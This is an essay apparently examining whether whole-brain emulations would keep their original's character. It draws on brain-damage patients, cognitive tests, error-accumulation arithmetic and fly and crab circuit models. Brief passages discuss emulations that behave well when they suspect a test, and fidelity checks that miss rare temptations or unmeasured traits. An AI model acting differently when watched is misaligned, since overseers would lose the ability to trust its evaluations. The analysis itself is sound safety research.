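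The eyes test did much better than the Stroop test, on which half the patients got at least 96.7% of their answers right. This is more impressive because the diagnostic criteria included poor executive function but not poor social understanding, which should have favoured the executive tests. Listing words did better still, but Schroeter and colleagues argue that it is not a purely executive test because fluency also depends on language and other abilities. The patients named only about 12 animals in a minute, compared with 26 for the healthy people, so many had lost more than social understanding. The results may not apply to someone whose other abilities are intact.

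Relatives' questionnaire answers separated the groups better than any of the tests did. This is striking, even though doctors' heavy reliance on relatives' accounts to diagnose bvFTD probably inflates the result.

Another approach is to test whether people recognise a faux pas in a short story. They say whether anyone did something awkward, and why. For example, a guest might complain about the soup without realising that the person beside her had cooked it. The Mini-SEA combines ten of these stories with 35 faces, each showing one of six emotions or a neutral expression. Custodio, Montesinos and colleagues gave it to 18 people with bvFTD and 33 with Alzheimer's disease in Lima, none of whom had more than six years of schooling (*Social Cognition and Behavioral Assessments Improve the Diagnosis of Behavioral Variant*, 2021). It distinguished the two diseases with high sensitivity and a specificity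 of 83%.

This comparison is harder than one with healthy people, because both groups had dementia. However, the team had used longer versions of the faux pas and eyes tests to help make the diagnoses, so the result is partly circular. Johnen and Bertoux also report that people with early bvFTD are often poor at noticing when someone breaks a social norm and at recognising negative emotions in faces.

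All these tests measure whether someone understands a social situation, and a person can understand one without caring about it. EVR and the men in Beer's study knew the social rules they failed to follow, and a swindler may read faces very well. The task in which Lockwood's patients squeezed a handle to earn money for a stranger is a better model for a test of character, because it measures what people are willing to do. But the task showed an average difference between groups, and nobody has established how well it would identify a changed individual.

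According to Johnen and Bertoux, patients with bvFTD may make inappropriate remarks during an examination if the setting is informal enough. A psychologist who chats with an emulation between tests might therefore notice a change that the test scores don't reflect.

### How reassuring is a pass?

Suppose the builders think there is a 20% chance that an emulation's character has changed. They give it a test of executive function that 30% of changed emulations fail (its sensitivity) and 95% of faithful ones pass (its specificity). These figures are invented to represent a test that patients like EVR usually pass.

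Of 1,000 such emulations, 200 would have changed and 800 would be faithful. The test would pass 140 of the changed ones and 760 of the faithful ones. If an emulation passed, the chance that it had changed would be 140 / (140 + 760), or about 16%. A pass would therefore lower the builders' estimate only from 20% to about 16%.

A social test with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% would be more useful. It would pass 40 changed emulations and 640 faithful ones, so a pass would lower the chance of a change to 40 / 680, or about 6%. But it would fail 160 changed emulations and 160 faithful ones, so only half of those that failed would have changed.

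The builders could use more tests like this weak one, but the tests' mistakes would not be independent. An emulation with EVR's fault would tend to pass them all, because each test would supply the structure that the emulation could not supply for itself. If the mistakes were independent, passing five tests would lower the chance of a change to about 5%. In the extreme case, where every changed emulation that passed one test also passed the other four, the extra tests would add no reassurance.

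### A battery for emulations

*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) gives the fullest proposal for testing an emulation. It suggests checking the simulated brain's activity, such as how often its neurons fire and how closely they fire together, and then testing the emulated person.

Most of their examples of the second kind are cognitive, such as mazes, mental rotation, memory for figures and sequences, language, card sorting, the Stroop test and a planning puzzle. They also suggest tests of manual skill, personal memories and professional knowledge. They mention social cognition, the ability to infer what others think and prosocial behaviour in a single sentence, without naming any tests. They give more detail on spiritual and mystical experience, naming two questionnaires. These examples are meant as illustrations, not a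 finished battery, but a battery built from them would test an emulation's memory far more thoroughly than its honesty.

Linssen and Koene want an emulation's scores to match the original's, whether those were high or low, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. This rule is better than the usual one in a clinic because a patient's scores can fall a long way and still look normal for the population. Comparing them with the patient's earlier scores would reveal the fall, as well as any unexpected improvement.

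They also want the builders to adjust a model to get the highest fidelity their resources allow. That would be risky if the builders used the same tests to tune the model and to judge the result. Suppose two settings gave the same memory scores, but the one that used fewer resources made the emulation slightly colder. If nothing in the battery measured warmth, the builders would choose that setting and report that they had lost nothing. They could reduce this risk by keeping some tests and some informants out of the tuning.

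Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive battery of tests "necessary, but not sufficient". They also expect uploading to change people. Someone who has left their body behind might reasonably want different things, so a different score on a personality test would not prove that the emulation was wrong. They suggest testing the emulation immediately after uploading, before it has had much time to reconsider its life.

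Early testing would help with this problem, but it would come too soon to show whether the emulation would neglect a job or a marriage. The builders could instead run two emulations from one scan with different modelling settings. Linssen and Koene propose comparisons of this kind to check choices such as the size of the simulation's time steps. Both emulations would have gone through the shock of uploading, so the shock alone would be unlikely to explain why one became much emotionally colder than the other. However, the comparison could not reveal an error that both models shared.

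### A trained distinguisher

*Faithful simulation* (Yudkowsky, 2016) asks how to specify an accurate enough emulation. In a comment on it, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to avoid listing the right tests in advance. He suggested that a model is adequate if an equally capable opponent, the distinguisher, has trouble telling it from the real system by its inputs and outputs.

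An emulation's builders might collect many records of how the original and the emulation responded to similar situations, then train an AI system to identify which of the two produced each unlabeled record. If it was right only about half the time, it would be doing no better than guessing. The emulation would not have to repeat the original's exact words, because the original's own wording would vary too. Nobody would have to define kindness beforehand, since the system could detect, for example, that one of the two had stopped asking after people's children.

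The distinguisher might also find differences that nobody cares about. An emulation may mention its new circumstances or stop complaining of knee pain, and a capable distinguisher would identify it at once. Christiano says the distinguisher needs to detect relevant differences, so someone still has to decide which ones are relevant. The builders could ask people who knew the original to judge the differences it finds. That seems easier than predicting them all in advance, though it brings back informants' biases.

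A more serious difficulty is that some changes show only in rare situations. Suppose an emulation behaves exactly like its original except when it could steal a large sum without being caught, and that this opportunity arises in one situation in 1,000. A distinguisher that saw one random situation at a time, and always recognised the emulation when the opportunity arose, would be right 50.05% of the time (0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1), which would look like guessing. Even a sample of 1,000 random situations would have a 37% chance of not including the opportunity.

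The distinguisher would do better if it could choose the situations and stage a temptation. But an emulation that knew people were checking it might suspect a trap and behave well. The builders would also need to know what the original person would have done, and many people have never had a chance to steal a large sum without getting caught.

Slow drift would also be hard to detect, because its effects might not appear until long after the first tests. Many of the patients in Corvol's study developed an impulse control disorder only after the study began, so a check at the start would have missed them. An emulation with a slightly wrong dopamine setting might take years to become a gambler. By then, the original might have died, perhaps in the scan itself, or might have changed too after living a different life. The distinguisher would need data on how much people normally change in five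 years, and even then it could not easily separate a fault from an unusual but healthy change.

Christiano also considered letting the distinguisher see measurements from inside the simulated brain, but doubted this would help much. It might help more than he expected for rare situations. Moretto's team, for example, detected the missing sweat response in patients with ventromedial damage without anyone facing a real choice. If the builders had recorded how the original's body and brain reacted to the thought of stealing from a friend, they could check whether the emulation still reacted the same way.

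## What errors would an emulation contain, and how would they add up?

An emulation would contain a very large number of small errors, and its builders could predict many of them from their methods. A rough calculation shows how much worse systematic errors could be than random ones.

### Where the errors would come from

Software that finds synapses in microscope images misses some, and different programs miss different ones. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) compared maps of the circuit that tracks a fly's heading. Two maps of the same fly, made with different synapse detectors, differed about 80% as much as maps of the two most similar flies. In the map that Minnick and colleagues used, the cells central to odour learning have about 37 outgoing links each, compared with about 200 in an earlier map of another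 fly.

Modellers also leave out connections deliberately. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) dropped every connection with fewer than five synapses, which is a common way to remove false detections. Linssen and Koene warn that missing synapses could erase or distort an emulation's memories.

An emulation's cells can have the wrong properties even if its wiring is right. Modellers usually give all neurons of one type the same properties, but *Morphological details contribute to neuronal response variability within the same cell type* reports that real neurons of one type respond differently, partly because of their shapes. Even if the average for a type is right, some emulated cells will be too excitable and others not excitable enough. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026)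 examined models with the same wiring that learned the same motion-detection task by adjusting 734 unknown values. One type of cell preferred brightening in one of the two best models and dimming in the other.

Other signals are missing from wiring maps. In a living fly, the neuron that triggers an escape jump drives a leg muscle's motor neuron partly through electrical junctions, which the map does not include. Minnick's team found only 13 chemical synapses between the two cells, and the signal did not get through until the team added a connection by hand. Neuromodulators are a bigger gap. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, brains use hundreds of neuromodulatory signals, and researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of them. Neurons also rely on slower chemistry, switching on genes and making new proteins to store lasting memories. An emulation without these processes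 might seem normal for an afternoon but remember little of it a week later.

The computer running the model adds errors of its own. It simulates the brain in small time steps, and if each step lasts a millisecond, two neurons that should fire 0.6 milliseconds apart may fire in the same step. A third neuron that responds mainly to simultaneous signals might then fire when it shouldn't. Many such false coincidences could make whole groups of neurons fire in lockstep. Linssen and Koene note that modellers often choose the step length by rule of thumb, and that halving it typically doubles the computation, so modellers always have a reason to use longer steps. They can also save memory by storing numbers less precisely. Computers normally use 64 bits for each number, but some brain models use eight or fewer.

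### Errors that cancel and errors that accumulate

Yudkowsky argued that an exact copy of a brain is out of reach because the brain is almost certainly chaotic, so any standard for an accurate copy has to allow some differences and exclude others. In his serotonin example, a tiny systematic skew turns the copy into a psychopath, so the standard has to exclude it.

He would have liked to check only small pieces of the brain, such as single neurons or a pair of neighbouring columns of cortex, because checking whole simulated brains might mean creating millions of people and ending their lives seconds later. But small checks can miss errors that add up. A change to one neuron may be no larger than random thermal noise, and so seem negligible. If every neuron has such a change, and all the changes shift some larger function of the brain in the same direction, the combined effect may be large.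 Similarly, it matters much more if every synapse releases slightly too much serotonin than if some release too much and others too little.

The psychopath example is probably too dramatic, since antidepressants substantially alter serotonin signalling without making people callous. But the argument about how errors add up does not depend on serotonin, and simple arithmetic supports it.

Suppose a neuron has 8,000 excitatory synapses with a total strength of 100 units and 2,000 inhibitory ones with a total of 95. Its net drive is 100 − 95 = 5. An average excitatory synapse has a strength of 0.0125 and an average inhibitory one 0.0475. If each synapse has an independent error of typically 10%, the errors partly cancel, and their total grows only with the square root of the number of synapses:

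- Excitatory: √8,000 × 0.1 × 0.0125 ≈ 0.11
- Inhibitory: √2,000 × 0.1 × 0.0475 ≈ 0.21
- Together: √(0.11² + 0.21²) ≈ 0.24, or about 5% of the net drive

If every excitatory synapse is instead 1% too strong, the errors don't cancel. Excitation rises from 100 to 101, which raises the net drive from 5 to 6, an increase of 20%. The error at each synapse is one-tenth as large as before, but the net drive shifts about four times as far.

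| Error | Typical shift in net drive | As a share of net drive |
|---|---|---|
| Independent 10% errors in all synapses | 0.24 | 5% |
| 10% errors in excitatory synapses, with a correlation of 0.01 between any two | 1.0 | 20% |
| Excitation 1% too strong | 1.0 | 20% |
| Excitation and inhibition both 1% too strong | 0.05 | 1% |
| Strengths rounded to the nearest of 256 values | 0.01 | 0.2% |
| Strengths rounded down to one of 256 values | 1.2 | 24% |

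The second row shows that errors can add up to a large total without being identical. A correlation of 0.01 would be almost undetectable in any pair of synapses, but across 8,000 synapses it makes the total error about nine times larger than if the errors were independent.

The last two rows assume that the computer stores each strength in eight bits, as one of 256 evenly spaced values from 0 to 0.1. Rounding to the nearest value does almost no harm. Always rounding down weakens an average excitatory synapse by less than 2%, so most synapses would pass a check that allowed 10% errors, but the neuron would lose almost a quarter of its drive. A rounding mistake in the software could therefore do more damage than a fairly inaccurate scan.

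The difference grows with the number of neurons. Across 10,000 such neurons, independent errors of 5% would average out to about 0.05%, while a shared error of 20% would stay at 20%.

These figures are based on the assumptions that all the synapses are equally active, that their effects simply add, and that excitation and inhibition nearly balance. If inhibition totalled 50 instead of 95, a 1% excess in excitation would raise the net drive by only 2%. If a few synapses were much stronger than the rest, random errors would cancel less well. Because a neuron fires only above a threshold, a 20% change in drive could have no effect on its firing or a very large one.

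Neurons in a network also react to one another, which can reverse the direction of an effect. *Assessing the Role of Inhibition in Stabilizing Neocortical Networks Requires Large-Scale Perturbation* reduced the input to inhibitory neurons in simulated networks. Whether those neurons paradoxically fired more depended on how many of them received less input. The same error can therefore have a different kind of effect when most cells of a type share it than when only a few do.

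### What feedback would correct

Living neurons partly correct lasting changes in their activity. A neuron that fires too much for hours or days tends to weaken its excitatory synapses or change its electrical properties until its activity returns to a target level. If this homeostatic feedback removed nine-tenths of any lasting deviation, the 20% shift would shrink to 2%.

*Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness* describes an experiment in which researchers cut off the supply of neuromodulators to a small circuit that controls part of a crab's stomach. The circuit's activity returned almost to normal within about 24 hours, even though the neuromodulators were still absent.

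An emulation with this kind of feedback would still need the right targets. If its builders set the target for one type of neuron 20% too high, the feedback would push every neuron of that type to the wrong level and counteract attempts to correct the neurons individually. The feedback also controls only a neuron's average activity, not what it responds to, so a region could have exactly the right average activity and still respond too weakly to another person's distress.

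### Chaos and the brain's own noise

If chaos doubled the difference between an emulation and its original every 50 milliseconds, a difference of one part in a million would reach full size in about a second. No scan could be accurate enough to prevent this, so an emulation would soon stop matching its original spike for spike.

The same is true of a living brain and a slightly disturbed version of itself. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch from the whiskers. They found that one extra spike in one neuron caused about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connected to. They calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, and that these fluctuations carry no information. They concluded that the cortex probably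 relies mainly on how often neurons fire, not on the exact timing of each spike.

*Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* found a similar spread of activity in awake mice. When researchers stimulated a single neuron in the visual cortex for a tenth of a second, about 15% of the neighbouring neurons they recorded fired more. People's characters stay stable despite stray spikes, so a single one must not be enough to alter someone's character.

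Some neurons are less noisy. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from neurons in mice while tracking exactly when the whiskers touched an object. The neurons' responses to touch often varied as little as is theoretically possible. Some of what looks like noise in other experiments may therefore come from unmeasured movements, and an emulation may have less room for error in some cells than London's figures suggest.

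Modellers can ignore fine detail when small-scale events affect larger-scale ones only through their averages, a condition called scale separation. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser, whose light physicists can predict without following each atom. Turbulent water lacks this separation because small eddies keep affecting large ones. In the brain, a simple rule for each synapse might replace the chemistry inside it. But Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's decisions, so the separation is not perfect.

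Their softer standard, that a model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, works well for random errors, but it can miss errors that neurons share if the builders apply it to one neuron at a time. Suppose each neuron has 3 millivolts of independent noise, and the emulation makes every neuron's voltage 1 millivolt too high. Each neuron would meet the standard, but averaged over 10,000 neurons, the noise falls to 0.03 millivolts while the error stays at 1 millivolt, more than 30 times as large. Real neurons share some of their noise, so the gap would be smaller, but the builders would still need to compare error with noise in whole populations as well as in single cells.

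### Disturbances that people survive

Synapses in living brains change all the time, even without learning. In 2008 Nobuaki Yasumatsu and colleagues watched dendritic spines, the tiny bumps on which most excitatory synapses form, in slices of rat hippocampus. The spines kept growing and shrinking even when they blocked the neurons' activity. In 2015 Alessio Attardo, James Fitzgerald and Mark Schnitzer followed spines in the hippocampus of living mice and estimated that they last one to two weeks on average. At that rate, the hippocampus would replace nearly all of its spines within a few weeks. Spines in the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, often last much longer.

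If human synapses also fluctuate, people keep a recognisable character for decades despite a great deal of random change. That is good evidence that character does not depend on the exact strength of each synapse, though it is indirect, because nobody has measured synaptic turnover and character in the same person. A living brain also changes gradually and keeps working throughout, so it has time to compensate, whereas an emulation would start with all its errors at once.

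People can also survive a complete interruption of brain activity. Surgeons sometimes repair a bulging artery deep in the brain by cooling the patient to about 10 °C and stopping the circulation for up to an hour. In *Killed by bad philosophy*, Hayworth (2010) explains that neurons stop communicating at this temperature, and he refers to hundreds of reports of patients who led high-functioning lives afterwards. Hayworth, a neuroscientist, advocates preserving brains for later uploading, and he gives no figures on how often patients' personalities changed. But if even some patients kept their personalities, personality must be stored in the brain's lasting structure and not only in its ongoing activity.

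The builders could therefore start an emulation in a state like waking from anaesthesia, without copying what every neuron was doing at the moment of the scan. This does not help with most of the other errors an emulation might contain, which are in the synapses, receptors and other proteins. Cooling slows the brain's chemistry but leaves these largely in place.

### Similar behaviour from different settings

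Lobsters have a circuit closely related to the one in the crab's stomach, and it produces a steady rhythm of three bursts. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified version with three neurons and seven synapses. They combined five or six versions of each neuron with five or six strengths for each synapse, which gave 20,250,000 circuits.

About 20% of the circuits produced the bursts in the right order. Only 2.2% also matched recordings from 99 lobsters on all 15 features that the researchers checked, such as how long each burst lasted. The successful circuits differed widely. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength the researchers had tried, from absent to extremely strong, if the other settings suited it, but the seventh almost always had to be weak.

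A circuit can therefore work well with a synapse far from its usual strength, but only if something else compensates. Nearly 98% of the combinations failed the strict test. This failure rate does not apply directly to an emulation, because its settings would start near the original's instead of ranging over everything possible.

In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned whether real circuits vary as much as the simulated ones. Later measurements suggest that real circuits do vary a good deal. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* reports that any given property of these circuits differs between animals by a factor of two to six.

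In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) built 100 circuits that had similar rhythms but very different settings, then changed the settings at random. All 100 were more sensitive to changes in the neurons' own electrical properties than to changes in the strength of their synapses. This may be partly because the researchers changed 27 cell properties but only seven synapses. If the result holds for larger brains, though, it is a problem for emulation, because wiring maps contain much more information about synapses than about the electrical properties of cells.

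Circuits that behave alike in ordinary conditions can also fail differently under stress. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* describes crabs whose stomach rhythms were almost indistinguishable until researchers heated or cooled them. The rhythms then failed at different temperatures, and in many different ways when heated. Similarly, an emulation might match its original on an ordinary day but not after a bereavement or a week without sleep. The analogy is distant, but the possibility is a reason to test emulations under strain.

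### How much error fly models tolerate

The fly's heading circuit is much more sensitive to small errors. A group of neurons holds a bump of activity whose position represents the direction the fly is facing. Yad and Nabila trained models of this circuit to remember a heading after the cue had gone, and the models were typically wrong by less than 1°. When they made all the connections 1% stronger or weaker, the error rose to between 10° and 28°.

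In the earlier arithmetic, a 1% change to excitation and inhibition together hardly mattered. But the heading circuit feeds its activity back into itself, so the same error acts again at every step. For comparison, a signal that loses 1% of its strength at each of 40 steps ends up with 67% of its original strength. Circuits that hold a mood or an intention for a long time may have a similar weakness, although nobody has shown that they work this way.

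Yad and Nabila added random disturbances during training, which made the models more robust but less precise. With the strongest disturbances, the usual error rose from 0.6° to 21.4°, while the error after a 5% cut in all the connections fell from 67° to about 22°. Living flies seem to rely partly on outside correction, because their heading signal drifted much more in darkness than when they could see a bright landmark.

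Other functions tolerate far larger errors. Minnick and colleagues note that Philip Shiu's model of the fly brain withstood a 30% change in the constant that sets the strength of every synapse. In their own model, the simulated fly still reached an average of 2.5 of the three odour sources after they removed 20% of its neurons at random. When they removed only the 1% of neurons with the most synapses, the fly reached none, mainly because its legs stopped working.

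The same model also contained a shared error that spared the flies' navigation but ruined their odour learning. Minnick's team gave the simulated flies a punishment signal that weakened the synapses linking an odour to approach. Flies in the original model then avoided the odour even if it had been absent during the punishment, because the odour-learning cells were active all the time. The team reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength and repeated the experiment. All 20 flies punished without the odour still went to it, and none of the 20 punished with it did. Flies in the original model had found 95% of their odour sources, so their navigation did not reveal the problem. An emulation with a comparable fault could know everything the original brain knew and still learn the wrong lessons from experience.

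To find out whether their errors were shared, builders would need to know the right answer, which a scan of a real brain does not supply. The Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, is generating synthetic brains whose wiring and behaviour are fully known, according to its *Carboncopies Connect* (2025). Researchers can try to reconstruct these brains from simulated data and count their mistakes. If a method consistently made one type of synapse too weak, a single correction could fix that error in every later emulation, whereas random errors would need fixing one by one. But the comparison could reveal only mistakes about features that the designers had included in the synthetic brains.

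## How far does evidence from patients carry over to emulations?

An emulation could make every synapse 2% too weak, but no patient has ever had that fault. Doctors see strokes, torn axons, dying cells and the effects of drugs, so anyone who uses patients as evidence about emulations has to decide which of these conditions most resembles each fault in an emulation.

| Condition | Closest fault in an emulation | Main difference |
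|---|---|---|
| Focal lesion from a stroke, tumour or operation | A lost or badly modelled block of the scan | Builders would notice a large missing block |
| Diffuse axonal injury | Missing connections in scattered places | Injury breaks long fibres, while software also misses individual synapses |
| Loss of one type of cell in early bvFTD | A wrong model of one type of cell | The faulty cells would still send signals |
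| Brain stimulation, or a drug that acts on dopamine or serotonin | A wrong setting in a whole circuit or brain | A living brain partly adapts to the treatment |

EVR and most of the other clear cases of changed character with intact intelligence had focal lesions, but a lost block is probably the least likely of the four faults. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a sceptical assessment of emulation as a tool for AI safety, estimates that imaging a human brain with electron microscopes would take 30 to 40 million slices. The frontal lesions in Manohar and colleagues' study averaged about 1.5% of a brain. To lose that much of a scan, technicians would have to ruin the equivalent of half a million slices, all from one place. They could more easily overlook a region that was complete but had the wrong settings. K.M.'s scarred frontal tissue did more harm than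 its removal, which suggests that such a region could be worse than a gap.

Scattered missing connections are much more likely, because tracing software always misses some. But patients with diffuse axonal injury usually think and remember less well too. If emulations with this fault resemble these patients, they would often do badly on ordinary tests, and their builders would know that something was wrong.

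Changing a global setting in the brain sometimes alters character and sometimes doesn't. Some people who take dopamine agonists gamble compulsively, though their memory and arithmetic are intact. Antidepressants drastically alter one part of the serotonin system but leave most people's characters much as they were. Builders of an emulation could therefore infer little about its character from the size of a global error unless they also knew which system the error affected.

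### Reasons to expect less change than in patients

Most lesions in these studies destroyed far more tissue than a small modelling error would disable. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, an essay on how much information it takes to specify a person, points out that elderly people have noticeably smaller brains than the young but usually remain themselves through decades of slow loss. That loss is a fair comparison for many small, independent errors, except that an emulation would have all of them from the start.

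The same essay argues that religious and political views, and other things people consider central to themselves, depend on only a small fraction of the brain. It reasons that some other mammals have about as many neurons as humans, so most human neurons must do basic work such as seeing and moving. If so, an error could be tiny compared with the whole brain but large compared with the part that supports these views and traits.

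Patients also change for reasons that an emulation would not share. A bruised brain swells, scar tissue can cause seizures, and bvFTD spreads. An emulation would have no swelling unless someone modelled it. Patients may lose their jobs and licences, and their relatives may start doing everything for them. An emulation would face different upheavals, since it would have lost its body and its family might be mourning the original.

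Published cases make personality change after brain damage look more common than it is. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with similar lesions, suppose 50 change dramatically. If doctors write up one in five of the dramatic cases and one in 200 of the others, they will publish about ten dramatic cases and five ordinary ones. Two-thirds of the published patients would then have changed dramatically, compared with 5% of the whole group. This problem also occurs in practice. When Burns and colleagues corrected for studies that may never have been published, their broad estimate of personality change after head injury fell by more than a third.

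This bias is a serious problem for any estimate of risk based on people who came to a doctor's attention because they had committed a crime. It matters much less for the claim that such changes are possible, which one well-documented patient is enough to establish. It also matters less for studies that choose patients by their lesion or medication and then measure how they behave, as Lockwood's and Weintraub's teams did.

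Case reports probably miss subtle personality changes too. A man who has become slightly less kind but does well on every test may never see a neurologist. To measure how often these changes occur, researchers could ask relatives to rate the personality of everyone scheduled for a certain brain operation, before and after it, and do the same for people having equally serious surgery elsewhere in the body. They would have to report results for all the patients, including those who had not changed.

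### Could the builders correct the fault?

An emulation's builders could change a setting and start again from the same moment, whereas EVR's surgeons could not put back the tissue he had lost. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes this combination of biological realism and easy manipulation as the main attraction of emulation for science. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects emulations to be cheap to copy, so builders could also expose one copy to a temptation and keep another that knew nothing about it.

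They could also compare the model with recordings of real brains. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that these recordings should ideally include deliberate changes to neural activity and a parallel record of behaviour. Such recordings would be much better evidence than a family's memories of what someone used to be like.

But builders can correct an emulation only if they have the right data, and scanning destroys the brain. If they found that they had failed to stain for an important protein, they could not scan the same brain again. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* therefore recommends using a first human wiring map to work out how the brain functions, identifying what that scan missed, and measuring it before anyone attempts an upload. This would protect later people better than the person whose brain provided the first map. Recordings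 made before a person's brain is scanned would help only partly, because the usual methods average over thousands or millions of neurons.

Slow changes, like the compulsions in Corvol's study, would be expensive to find. The 2026 assessment estimates that a human emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour to run, at no more than about five times real-time speed. At that speed, watching an emulation for five years of its own time would take a year and cost about $350 million. The builders would also have kept a person under observation for five years just to find out whether they had made a mistake.

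### Reasons to expect more

A stroke leaves most of the brain undamaged, and the healthy part can take over some of the lost functions, as it seems to have done after E.L.'s injury. If an emulation used a wrong model for one type of cell, every cell of that type would be wrong, leaving no healthy ones to take over. Because the cells would share the same error, its effects would add up instead of canceling as random errors would.

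An emulation with the wrong rules for learning could start out accurate and get worse. The 2026 assessment separates the rules by which neurons respond to signals from the rules by which synapses change. It considers the response rules robust, since people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, but considers the learning rules fragile. Sedatives called benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and lack of sleep disrupts memory storage, partly by interfering with protein production. The assessment predicts that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would resemble a person after long exposure to a drug, recognisable but with a different personality and emotional reactions.

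The evidence only partly supports this contrast. Citalopram shifted moral judgements after a single dose, before much learning could have happened, and damage that leaves speech intact can still severely impair someone's judgement. But a simple calculation shows why wrong learning rules would be hard to detect at first.

Suppose someone has learned that a slot machine pays out on 30% of plays. After each win, their expectation moves 2% of the way towards 1. After each loss, it should move 2% of the way towards 0, but a fault in the emulation reduces the step after a loss to 1%. If p is the chance of winning and a and b are the step sizes after wins and losses, the expectation settles at pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). This is 0.30 with equal steps, but the fault raises it to 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.007), or about 0.46.

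On its first day, the emulation would expect to win 30% of the time, just like the original. Its average expectation would rise to about 32% after ten plays and about 42% after 100. In this example the drift stops at 46%, but a person who expects to win more often may also play more often, which would speed up the drift.

Most existing brain models keep their synapses fixed, which avoids the problem of wrong learning rules. Testing an emulation in that state could reveal faults in how it responds, but not in how it would learn over the next year. The 2026 assessment adds that wrong learning rules might push a model into states that no living brain can enter. Patients would then be a poor guide to how bad the result could be.

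### The all-or-nothing view

In an online debate around 2010 about whether emulation would be a safer route to advanced AI, one participant argued that emulation is nearly all-or-nothing, in that an emulation that works at all will have motives fairly close to the original person's. Designers of other kinds of AI, the participant said, can neglect safety and still produce something that works. The participant accepted that emulations might have something like brain damage but expected this to be a less severe problem than the compromises designers make in other AI.

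Someone else reached a similar conclusion by thinking about feedback. If the interactions between simulated neurons contain significant errors, the errors compound, and within minutes the emulation no longer seems human. If the errors are small enough, the brain's own feedback suppresses them and nobody can tell the emulation from the original. Intermediate cases should be rare, because the errors would have to build up very slowly. The person suggested this tentatively and had taken only an introductory course in neuroscience, but many people seem to find the basic idea natural.

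Patients are good evidence against a sharp division between health and collapse, because some have stable conditions between the two. EVR remained capable but unreliable for at least eight years, and feedback neither restored his old character nor made his mind collapse. The man with the brain stimulator could be both manic and mobile on one setting.

The drug cases may not count against the feedback argument, because a drug changes how much of a transmitter is present while the cells still process information by their usual rules. A modelling error could change those rules, and no drug trial shows what would happen then. Genetic variation is a closer comparison. The 2026 assessment cites a variant of an enzyme called COMT, differing by a single amino acid, that measurably affects how people think. People with either version are ordinary people, so at least some changes to the brain's machinery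 make a person only slightly different. But their brains developed with the variant, whereas an emulation would acquire its errors suddenly.

Early emulations have also been partial successes. Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly found its odour sources despite several known faults. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (Grace, 2014), which summarises part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes the human equivalent, a copy that can do some of the things people do but is alien in other respects.

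The original claim, however, was comparative, which makes it harder to dismiss. Most of the patients kept most of their human motives. EVR stayed courteous, and people with ventromedial damage still almost always refused to hurt others for their own benefit. An emulation with similar damage might well have more familiar motives than an AI built from scratch. But most people want more than familiar motives from a trustee, because people with familiar motives sometimes embezzle.

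### Ability before character

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who promotes research into raising human intelligence, thinks emulation carries an unusually high risk of producing a humanlike mind with distorted values. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Benson-Tilsen argues that the structures beneath the cortex are especially important for values and physically more varied than the cortex, so modelling them accurately would take much more scientific work. Builders would copy what they could and fill the gaps with whatever made the model work. Benson-Tilsen has also pointed out that checking whether a model can solve problems is easier than checking whether it gets angry at the right times. The first capable emulations might therefore lack the parts of the brain that make people care about one another.

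Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, which supplies rewards. The learning parts have much the same structure in humans and squirrels, but different rewards lead humans to learn social deception and squirrels to learn to bury nuts. An emulation with an accurate cortex and the wrong rewards might keep everything the original had learned but start learning quite different things.

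The clinical evidence only partly supports this. Small lesions in the basal ganglia took away people's initiative but left their intelligence normal, as the argument would predict. But EVR's damage was in the cortex, and so is much of the earliest damage in bvFTD. An emulation could therefore have similar faults even if it modeled everything beneath the cortex perfectly.

An emulation without a working steering subsystem might not be dangerous at first, because it might sit idle like Laplane's patients. The greater risk may come from how its builders fix this. If they raise its simulated dopamine level until it becomes active, they might also make it reckless, which is the same trade-off the man with the stimulator faced.

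Benson-Tilsen's point about checking has better support. EVR passed the usual tests, and Linssen and Koene's proposed battery covers memory much better than character. Commercial pressure could make this problem worse. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a project that makes progress is much more likely to solve between 5% and 95% of the problems than nearly all of them, and that some of a brain's capabilities are much easier to reproduce than a whole person. If a company's model could already write software, the company might see little reason to spend another ten years reproducing the capacity for guilt.

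There is one reason for optimism. If the rules by which neurons work differ much less between people than their wiring does, as the 2026 assessment predicts, scientists would have to work out most of those rules only once. They could then check their model of the steering subsystem against many brains before they used it to emulate any one person.

### Wyeth's case for trusting uploads

People who favour emulation as a route to safe AI usually base their case on the original person. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* says that with an emulation "we kinda know what we're getting". *Digital people could make AI safer* says that people could trust a properly made emulation's judgement as much as any human's. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* suggests that an upload might be more reliably aligned with human interests than a language model.

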